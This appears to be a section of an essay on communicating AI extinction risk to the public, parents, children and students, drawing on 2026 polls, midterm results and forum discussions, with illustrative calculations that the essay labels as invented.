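Many Americans now express the views campaigners hoped they would. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

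According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If outreach produced the increase, which these figures can't establish, it reached only liberals. An issue associated with one party can win elections, but it is likely to lose support whenever that party does.

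Fear of extinction from AI filled the news for weeks in September 2026, but it did not quickly lead to legislation. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that it might not happen quickly. By the end of the month, the only thing Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak measure on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

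The election results gave more support to the public-pressure argument. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI, helped Democrats win control of Congress, while well-funded groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, add that one committee supporting regulation won all six races in which it spent money. In a poll they cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more said that about corruption or the cost of living. But they say it is unclear how much AI affected the results.

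Voters can probably punish politicians over AI, at least when the issue is a building near their homes. That fits the finding that concrete harms mobilise people better than the risk of extinction does. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, and it may pass a stronger law.

Outreach can also make things worse. The LessWrong commenter who said nobody had hidden the arguments had once expected that spreading them would help safety research more than AI development. The commenter was no longer sure, because warnings about a very powerful technology also attract people who want to build it. The commenter cited *Slaughterbots*, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Most of the safety researchers the commenter had spoken to thought the campaign was a mistake, because it had probably alienated the military without clearly delaying anything.

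### An invented campaign

Some invented numbers show how a campaign could do good overall and still be bad for the people who hear it. Suppose it reaches 100,000 people, and 2% of them have 30 bad days each because of it. That makes 60,000 bad days, or about 164 person-years. Suppose it also lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, who have 40 years left on average, that saves 320 person-years in expectation:

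8,000,000,000 × 40 × 0.000000001 = 320

The campaign has a net benefit of 156 person-years, even though the calculation counts a bad day as a day of life lost and leaves out everyone not yet born.

The average listener, however, loses about 14 hours (0.6 days) and gains a little over one second (about 0.000015 days). Together, the 100,000 listeners have 60,000 bad days and gain about a day and a half of life. Nearly all the benefit goes to people who never saw the campaign. For the average listener to break even, the campaign would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 24,000, which would be a startling achievement.

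Some listeners would gladly give up 14 hours for that, since their children are among the 8 billion, but a campaigner with a mailing list can't tell who they are. So the campaign isn't kind to its listeners, even if the total benefit outweighs what they lose. Whether that benefit makes it permissible to impose the loss on people who haven't agreed to it is a separate question.

The total also depends on the assumption that the campaign lowers the risk. If it instead raised the risk by one in a billion, perhaps by making worried people look like cranks or by getting an investor interested in AI, it would lose 320 expected person-years on top of the 164. If those were the only two possibilities, a campaigner would need to be about 76% sure of helping for the campaign to be worth running.

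## Children, teenagers and telling on conditions

Some people who fear AI doom think nobody should hide the danger, but that how much to say should depend on the listener's age, questions and ability to act. Parents need a view on this sooner than most people, because they can't easily avoid their children's questions and have to deal with any bad dreams that follow.

### Young children

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers someone who asks whether to tell children there is a substantial chance they won't get to grow up. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and thinks that if people build AGI reasonably soon, it will very likely wipe out everything of value. He would not hide this from his own children, just as he would not hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling a child "you may not get to grow up", and he thinks a serious talk like the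 one parents give about drugs would only distress them. Parents give that talk because their child may be offered drugs and need to refuse, but a seven-year-old has no similar choice to make about superintelligence.

One reader asked how and when Mowshowitz would tell his children about the danger from AI. The reader had never seen a concrete policy for this and thought it mattered to anyone deciding whether to have kids. Nobody supplied one, but another reader replied that every child learns about death, many have had to face the threat of war, and there is no concrete policy for explaining those either.

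Without a policy, "don't hide it" means very little for a small child. A four-year-old can't ask about something they have never heard of, so a parent who waits for questions will keep quiet for several years.

Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, sums up what she and her husband tell their children as "Not a lot." They have occasionally talked about AI, and a bit more about biological threats, but the children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they lived through. They worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they hear more about those outside the family. One daughter became interested in extinction at about four, after learning what happened to the dinosaurs. She occasionally checked the window for asteroids but didn't seem disturbed. The older children have said they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

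Wise's husband got a harder question from an eight-year-old, who asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. He said they definitely wouldn't, because as long as the child was alive, humans wouldn't be extinct. The child replied that this didn't make them feel better. His answer was true, but the child wanted to know whether something was going to kill everybody, and noticed that he had dodged the question.

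Wise thinks young children mainly mind dying themselves and being separated from people they love, so everyone else dying too adds little and might even be a comfort, because nobody would be left behind. Learning about death in general seemed to cause little beyond some tears at bedtime. This is mildly reassuring for parents who answer questions honestly, but it comes from one family, and the children stayed calm partly because they didn't understand. They also had parents who could discuss extinction without panicking.

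Wise is trying to change how her family lives more than what she tells the children. She wants them to travel more, even when it means missing school, and to get more hugs. They still go to school, because the pandemic left her thinking they would be no happier out of it. She also admits she may be wrong about AI or its timing, and doesn't want to be a crackpot who failed to prepare them for a fairly normal future. The children can enjoy the trips without knowing the reason for them, just as the mother-in-law could enjoy an invitation for August.

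Parents can't fully control when their children hear about AI doom. Molly Kinder, the mother in Shammas's report for CNN, had founded an organization that studies AI's effects on jobs. She still stopped in the street when she read the extinction warnings in September 2026, a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. She said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". A parent in that state may badly need to talk to someone, but shouldn't confide in a child that young.

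Older children may see the same posts. Their parents can truthfully say that clever people are working on the problem, but not that it is under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

General advice to parents doesn't help much with a question like that. The guide *ai literacy* (2026) recommends "curiosity, not anxiety", which means staying calm, thinking out loud and covering both the benefits and the limits of the technology. *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026) opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, but the summary under its headline calls for conversations that make children feel at ease with the technology. Staying calm is good advice for any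 subject, but a parent who aims to put a child at ease will be tempted to say reassuring things even if they are false.

### Teenagers and students

Teenagers have more use for the answers. A 15-year-old wrote on LessWrong that an AI far beyond human ability would more likely than not exist before they finished high school, and wondered whether to prepare for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. The teenager also found it bizarre that people in their twenties and thirties were calling their own futures uncertain. This teenager didn't need a warning, but could have used help deciding whether to prepare for the exams.

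They were responding to a December 2025 essay by a university student about to turn 20. Over one semester, Anthropic's chatbot Claude had gone from not understanding the student's homework to solving it easily. The student had stopped going to lectures, and described months of crying at the sight of a leaf or a building because the world that contained them might end. The student wanted to help and worked to exhaustion, despite expecting any effect on the risk to "round down to zero".

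Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, told the student in a comment that they were extremely likely to live into their thirties and forties, and probably their hundreds. Another reader asked him to put a number on "extremely likely". The essay and the responses to it made Barak worry about young people on the forum, so he wrote them a longer answer, *You will be OK*.

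Barak thinks governments and companies should prepare for AI doom even if its probability is small. He advises individuals who can't change that probability to concentrate on the futures without doom, where their choices matter. For a danger they can partly control, he suggests taking sensible precautions, like wearing a seat belt, and then putting the danger out of mind. He points out that a generation of Americans and Russians lived with the possibility of nuclear war and still went about their lives.

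This reasoning works perfectly if your choices make no difference in the cases where the world ends. X then drops out, and a student should plan for a normal future whether doom is 1% or 90% likely. But they do make a difference, because people have to live through the years before the end. Suppose a year of dull studying costs a student 1 unit of happiness now and returns 5 units later, provided that doom doesn't come first. Studying is worthwhile if

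5 × (1 − X) > 1

which means that X must be below 80%. At 10%, the student gives up 1 unit for an expected 4.5. If the course returned only 1.2 units, it would stop being worthwhile once X passed about 17%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that Barak is right about the big decisions unless doom is very likely, and that a frightened student might reasonably drop a few things that were barely worth doing anyway. The 15-year-old should probably prepare for the exams.

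Mowshowitz is much gloomier than Barak but gives similar advice. He thinks that living as though there were no tomorrow feels empty within a year, and that even people who expect doom within a decade would have time to regret it. Employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to need them, though many of them presumably lived to old age.

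So many readers objected to the title of Barak's post, "You will be OK", that he added an explanation on January 1, 2026. He meant that AI would most likely make life much better for the vast majority of people, and that even readers who disagreed should live from day to day as if they were going to be OK. He did not mean that every reader would be fine or that a catastrophe was impossible. He offered a longer, more accurate title but kept the short one. Keeping it was a mistake, because it expresses as much certainty as "everyone is going to die", and more people read a title than an addendum. One commenter pointed out that the title makes a factual claim while the post mostly gives advice. The advice could be good even if the claim turned out to be false.

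Other readers minded who was reassuring them. Barak had a well-paid job at an AI company and far more savings than one reader, who said his reassurance felt like someone on a hill telling people on the beach that they would be fine as a tsunami came in. Barak answered that when the danger is extinction, nobody has a hill to stand on, only a two-inch mound of sand. He accepted that he was well off, which does matter if the danger is unemployment.

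A reader who had worked with hospice patients said the most peaceful ones had accepted what was coming, and thought it was paternalistic to tell worried people, in effect, that the experts had things covered. Barak rejected the comparison because he thinks doom is far less likely than a hospice patient's death. An employee of Soares's institute told Barak that the same attempt at comfort would have been welcome from a trusted older friend or relative, but not from somebody making millions out of what could be humanity's biggest mistake. So a parent or a favorite teacher may be able to say things that an AI company's employee can't.

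Several replies said that Barak had addressed the wrong fear. Hearing that humanity will probably survive won't do much to reassure a 20-year-old who is afraid of never finding a job. One commenter was often asked what to study, and could honestly say only "I don't know" and that entry-level software was a bad bet. Another said the uncertainty itself was the problem, because experts disagree and young people have to form their own view of a difficult technical subject before they can plan anything. They may also have no safety net if they get it wrong. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and maybe not the most important part.

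The student later explained that the essay had sounded more depressed than they intended, and that they were pretty happy most days. Barak wrote out of concern for young people, but a person can misjudge a listener as easily when offering unrequested comfort as when giving a warning.

### How young people cope with other threats

No study appears to have measured how being told about AI doom affects children or teenagers. The young people in these discussions chose to write about it on a specialist forum, so they probably think about it far more than their classmates do.

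The evidence on climate change is better. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond. If AI is similar, teenagers may find it particularly upsetting to hear that the adults in charge are ignoring the danger. But scientists broadly agree about climate change and its effects are already visible, while experts disagree enormously about AI doom. The survey also questioned people only once, so, like the surveys of AI anxiety in adults, it can't show whether warnings caused the distress.

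Barak and Mowshowitz both rely on the comparison with nuclear war. The Cold War shows that most people can carry on under such a threat, but it doesn't show that learning about the threat as children did them no harm. Families could also prepare for a nuclear war by storing food, which wouldn't protect them from a hostile superintelligence. One of Barak's critics argued that fairly simple precautions would have made people much more likely to survive a nuclear war, and that storing two or three years' food would have cost relatively little. The critic thought society neglected such precautions partly because people assumed that either there would be no war or everyone would die.

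The criticism is also a problem for Barak's advice, because people who have stopped thinking about a danger won't press anyone to prepare for it. Barak mentions that the American plan to build fallout shelters for most citizens lost its funding in the 1970s, and concedes that this may have been wrong. He thinks people can hold governments and companies to account without living in fear, which is plausible for an adult who can vote and then stop worrying, but may be harder for a 15-year-old who can't vote.

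### Conditions for any audience

People who take the middle position would put much the same limits on warning an adult. They would want the speaker to pick the right occasion, stay to answer questions, avoid presenting doom as certain, and give the listener something to do.

Someone asked Mowshowitz whether it was cruel to tell ordinary people what was coming, and whether he would tell a dying grandmother that there probably isn't a heaven. He wouldn't lie if she asked. But he thinks it would be cruel to raise the subject unless her beliefs were making her decisions or her experience worse, and he would first consider whether she would want to know.

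His exception for decisions covers a 17-year-old who is about to choose a degree, but not the mother-in-law. AI might change what the 17-year-old should study, so an adult has a reason to bring it up, though not the night before an exam. The listener's temperament matters too. One of Wise's readers generally avoids mentioning AI around a girlfriend who became very anxious while listening to a podcast about it.

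The student who was about to turn 20 had also given a talk to some first-year students, showing them graphs of AI progress and asking them to extend the lines. When the student paused for questions, the audience was stunned into silence. The student worried about having scared them without offering many good solutions, and that there might be no good solutions left. A better talk wouldn't solve a lack of solutions, but a speaker can stay behind afterwards, admit to not knowing, and ask a week later how people are doing.

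Mowshowitz tells readers not to adopt his estimate of p(doom) or anyone else's, and not to go along with the people around them. If the question is going to affect their major decisions or keep them awake, he says, they should work out their own answer. He recalls an earlier scare in which people acted as if they had no future, because of beliefs that made little physical sense and had spread mostly from friend to friend. A 15-year-old can't easily work out an answer alone and will probably borrow one from an adult they trust. That adult should at least mention that other well-informed people would give a very different number.

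For some dangers, it is easy to give the listener something to do. *ai literacy* suggests that families agree on a code word so that nobody falls for a fake message from a relative. A child can learn it in a minute, and it protects against that trick. There is no similar precaution against AI doom. A teenager can sign a petition or give up chatbots and feel better afterwards, but one signature changes almost nothing. If the adult who suggested it lets the teenager think otherwise, the comfort depends on a false belief, just as it would if the adult claimed to be only "mildly concerned".

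A reader recommended comparing your efforts with other people's, or with your own last year, because comparing them with the whole problem is demoralizing. The student rejected this kind of comfort, replying that you can be a better sprinter than your neighbor and still lose to a 747, and that you can accept this and be happy.

More ambitious actions can do harm. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making the systems more powerful, which he thinks makes the situation worse. If an adult steers a frightened 17-year-old towards a career in AI, the teenager could feel useful while adding to the danger.

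The condition rules out telling almost anybody if listeners must be able to lower the risk noticeably on their own, and it rules out nobody if a token gesture is enough. It is more useful as a requirement to be honest about what an action can achieve. Seeing more of your friends, for instance, is worth doing even though it won't stop anything. An 18-year-old who replied to the student's essay had held a winter solstice gathering for three people including the host, perhaps the first of its kind in China. Reading the essay had made the 18-year-old feel less alone. The gathering didn't make AI any safer, and the people there didn't have to believe it did.
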